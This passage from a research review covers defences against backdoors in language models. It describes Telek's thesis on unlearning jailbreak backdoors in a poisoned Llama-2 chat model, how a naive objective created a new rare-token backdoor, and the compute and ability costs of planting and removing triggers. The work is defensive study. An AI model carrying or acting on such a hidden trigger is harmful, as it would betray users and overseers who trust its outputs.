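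Hu and colleagues also tried removing the term for flagged inputs from the objective, which left ordinary fine-tuning on clean text, and the backdoor mostly survived. When they removed the term for clean inputs instead, the backdoor vanished but the model became useless.

The objective trains the copy to avoid one answer but doesn't specify which to give instead. This is enough for classifying film reviews, where the only alternative to the wrong label is the right one, but a chatbot can give many different wrong answers. In *Evaluating Backdoor Defense Techniques for Large Language Models*, a Cambridge master's thesis, Telek (2024) describes a chatbot trained simply to maximise its error on triggered examples. The model learned to answer the trigger by repeating a rare token, which amounts to a new backdoor.

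Telek's remedy was to move the error $L$ on flagged examples towards a set level $t$, by replacing $L$ with $|L - t| + t$ in training. This raises the error when it is below $t$ and lowers it when it is above. The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token, so an error of $t$ corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-t}$ per token of the attacker's text. This probability is 61% for $t = 0.5$, 37% for $t = 1$ and 22% for $t = 1.5$.

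The thesis applied this while a Llama-2 chat model was learning from poisoned data, so it tested whether unlearning could prevent a jailbreak backdoor from forming. Telek simulated the detector and could set its accuracy. When the detector correctly classified at least 75% of clean examples and at least 75% of poisoned ones, levels of 1 and 1.5 kept the ASR at 0% and left general knowledge unchanged. A level of 0.5 left an average ASR of 29% to 70%, which might be expected because the attacker's words remain more likely than not.

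Pairing the trigger with a correct answer avoids the problem because it gives the model a definite output to learn, but the defender has to supply that answer. Bouger and colleagues could use the original continuation of each document, but for a real input that a detector has flagged, someone would have to write or generate a good response.

### What the training costs

Removing backdoors with the trigger did little harm to general ability in Bouger and colleagues' tests. In five of the six models, no removal changed the score on any of three benchmarks by more than one point. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing a fixed-sentence backdoor lowered the general-knowledge score from 36.4% to about 34%, but the clean control's score fell just as far.

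Planting the backdoors did more damage. The 50 steps of training on web text lowered general knowledge from 60.3% to 54.0% in the smaller Qwen model and from 74.7% to 70.0% in the larger one. The clean control scored nearly the same as the backdoored models, and Bouger and colleagues attribute the loss to the web text itself. A developer who planted backdoors to remove them would risk the same loss, although *Backdoor Collapse* avoided it with a different kind of training data.

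Removing the backdoor without the trigger was harder in the Llama replication. Training on the pirate answers removed it in fewer than 32 steps at a high learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The researchers describe the resulting loss of ability as fairly substantial, though they expect further training could recover most of it. On the 8B model whose backdoor was hard to remove, raising the rate cut the ASR only to about 50% and lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%.

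These methods require little computing by the standards of language models. Each of Bouger and colleagues' steps used 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so 20 steps come to about 84 million tokens. Training usually takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives roughly $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations for an 8-billion-parameter model, or a few hours on one data-centre graphics card. The smaller experiments needed far less. But all of these methods require access to the weights and enough memory to train them, although LoRA reduces the amount of memory needed.

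None of these studies retrained its cured models on a few poisoned examples, as researchers have done with image classifiers, so it is unknown how easily most of these backdoors would return.
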